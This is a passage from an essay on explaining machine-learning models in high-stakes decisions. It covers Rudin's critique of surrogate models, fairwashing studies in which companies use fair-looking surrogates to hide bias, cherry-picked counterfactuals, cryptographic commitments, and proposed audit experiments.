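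*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should not use surrogates to justify decisions about bail, parole or medical care. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the original, and nobody would need a second model. So any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90% of decisions gives a wrong account of one in ten, and the people affected usually can't tell whether their own case is among those.

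Even where the predictions agree, the surrogate may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Claims about mechanism, such as which features f uses, need tests on f itself. Rudin also objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In one case, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly the same.

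Rudin argues that the original is often unnecessary, because complex models and simple ones differ little in accuracy on data with meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three in four forms with 130 entries contain an error. Vidal and Ferry describe the Rashomon effect, which gives a reason to expect such simple substitutes. Many models often reach almost the same accuracy on a task while relying on different features, so one can choose a simple model among them.

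These points create a dilemma for anyone who offers a readable surrogate. If the surrogate does the task as well as the original, it should replace the original. If it does worse, as Eshbaugh's linear surrogates did, the explanation leaves out whatever makes the original better.

### Fairwashing

Rudin's argument assumes that whoever builds the surrogate is honest. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed what a dishonest company could do. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions, and the company answers with a readable surrogate. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and searched for short lists of rules with a low value of

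(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length

where β and λ set the importance of fairness and brevity. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the original, they then picked the one with the highest fidelity.

The originals were random forests. On US census data, the forest's predictions of high income had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen rule list had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. An auditing tool ranked gender as the forest's second most important feature and the list's least important. On records of criminal defendants, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list agreed with the forest on only 74.8% of people, which might have made an auditor suspicious. Explaining one decision at a time was easier, because for every woman in the test whom the forest rejected, some rule list gave the same answer and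 was perfectly fair among people similar to her.

A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still hide unfairness. If f and g disagree on a share d₀ of one group and d₁ of the other, their unfairness can differ by as much as d₀ + d₁. At 90.8% fidelity, they disagree on 9.2% of people. If all of those people belong to a group that makes up a third of the population, the disagreement affects 27.6% of that group, which is enough to hide a gap twice as large as the forest's. Reporting fidelity separately for each group lets readers calculate a limit on how much unfairness the surrogate can hide.

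Later experiments made the problem look worse. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested four data sets and four kinds of original model, including deep networks. Logistic-regression surrogates with less than half the original's unfairness had fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on criminal records. The surrogates worked about as well for people outside the complaining group, and for other models trained on the same task. Auditors therefore can't rely on a sudden drop in fidelity to reveal the manipulation.

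Honest surrogates can also understate unfairness. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, considered a surrogate that makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If it accepts a share T of the people whom the original accepts and a share F of those whom the original rejects, then

unfairness of g = (T − F) × unfairness of f

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a surrogate shrinks a gap of 0.20 to 0.16 without any bad intent. Deliberate fairwashing makes the error rates differ between groups, so Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector that measures this difference. A company that knows about the detector can still fairwash, but only to a limited extent. For one original with a gap of 0.214, a strict setting allowed a surrogate with a gap of 0.107, and a looser setting allowed one with no gap.

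Auditors don't need a surrogate to measure this kind of unfairness, because they can compute the original's gap from the complainants' data and the decisions these people received, which they already have. A surrogate matters only when the company uses it to argue that the gap has an innocent cause, and fidelity can't support that kind of claim.

### True explanations that mislead

Supporters of surrogates can answer Rudin's logical point, because a surrogate g that differs from the original network f on some inputs can still support true claims about f. Bassan and colleagues' reduced networks are poor copies of the original, but the reasons certified using them still hold for it. Even a surrogate that matches f perfectly doesn't make f readable, since a decision diagram can compute the same function in a different form.

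Certified regions can also answer the complaint that one in ten explanations is wrong, which has force because nobody knows which ones. A system can mark whether a proof covers each decision, as Brassart and Simon propose for positive decisions. A person whose decision is not covered then gets no explanation, which is better than a false one. Companies should report coverage by group and by type of decision, because otherwise they could leave uncovered the decisions they would rather not explain.

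A provably correct explanation can still be chosen to mislead. In the earlier loan example, the combined model accepts men at a lower income than women. A lender using it could hide this discrimination by giving the true and provable reason "an income of 60 is sufficient". A lender can also hide discrimination by choosing among counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected woman with five valid counterfactuals. The one that changes the fewest features changes her income and gender, while the one with the smallest overall distance changes her income, job type and age but not her gender. Both criteria are respectable, and the lender can choose between them after seeing the results. In the paper's experiments, cherry-picked explanations were often statistically indistinguishable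 from honest ones, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure.

Cryptography closes part of this gap. With *ExpProof* (2025), a company commits in advance to its model's weights and its explanation method's settings, then proves for each explanation that it followed them, without revealing the model. This prevents the company from switching criteria afterwards, but it doesn't show that the method's explanations are faithful. It also wouldn't help if the company committed to a model with a built-in attack. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes one such attack, in which a biased classifier is paired with a detector that sends an auditor's artificial queries to a harmless classifier instead. A proof covering every input in a region would expose the bias, because it doesn't depend on which inputs the auditor tries.

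### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For decisions based on tables of meaningful features, the question is mainly whether a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. Researchers could test this by putting equal effort into building the best model of each kind for the same task and comparing them on new cases. If the difference in accuracy is negligible across many high-stakes tasks, Rudin is right about those tasks, and better surrogates would not change that. The evidence from COMPAS already points that way, so the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to deploy the opaque model.

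For images and language, where opaque networks have a large lead, a useful experiment would be to train networks with known faults, such as a hidden dependence on gender or a rare region of wrongly accepted inputs, and have auditors look for them. Some auditors would get a surrogate with a fidelity score, others a surrogate with certified reasons and stated coverage, and others only the ability to query the network. Counting the faults each group finds and the false accusations it makes would show whether surrogates help and whether the guarantees justify their computing time. Bassan and colleagues measured the size and speed of explanations, and the fairwashing studies measured fidelity and unfairness, but neither tested whether people reached the right conclusion about the original. Certified reasons would also have to hold for changes much larger than 1% of a pixel's range before success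 with them in the experiment would matter much outside the laboratory.
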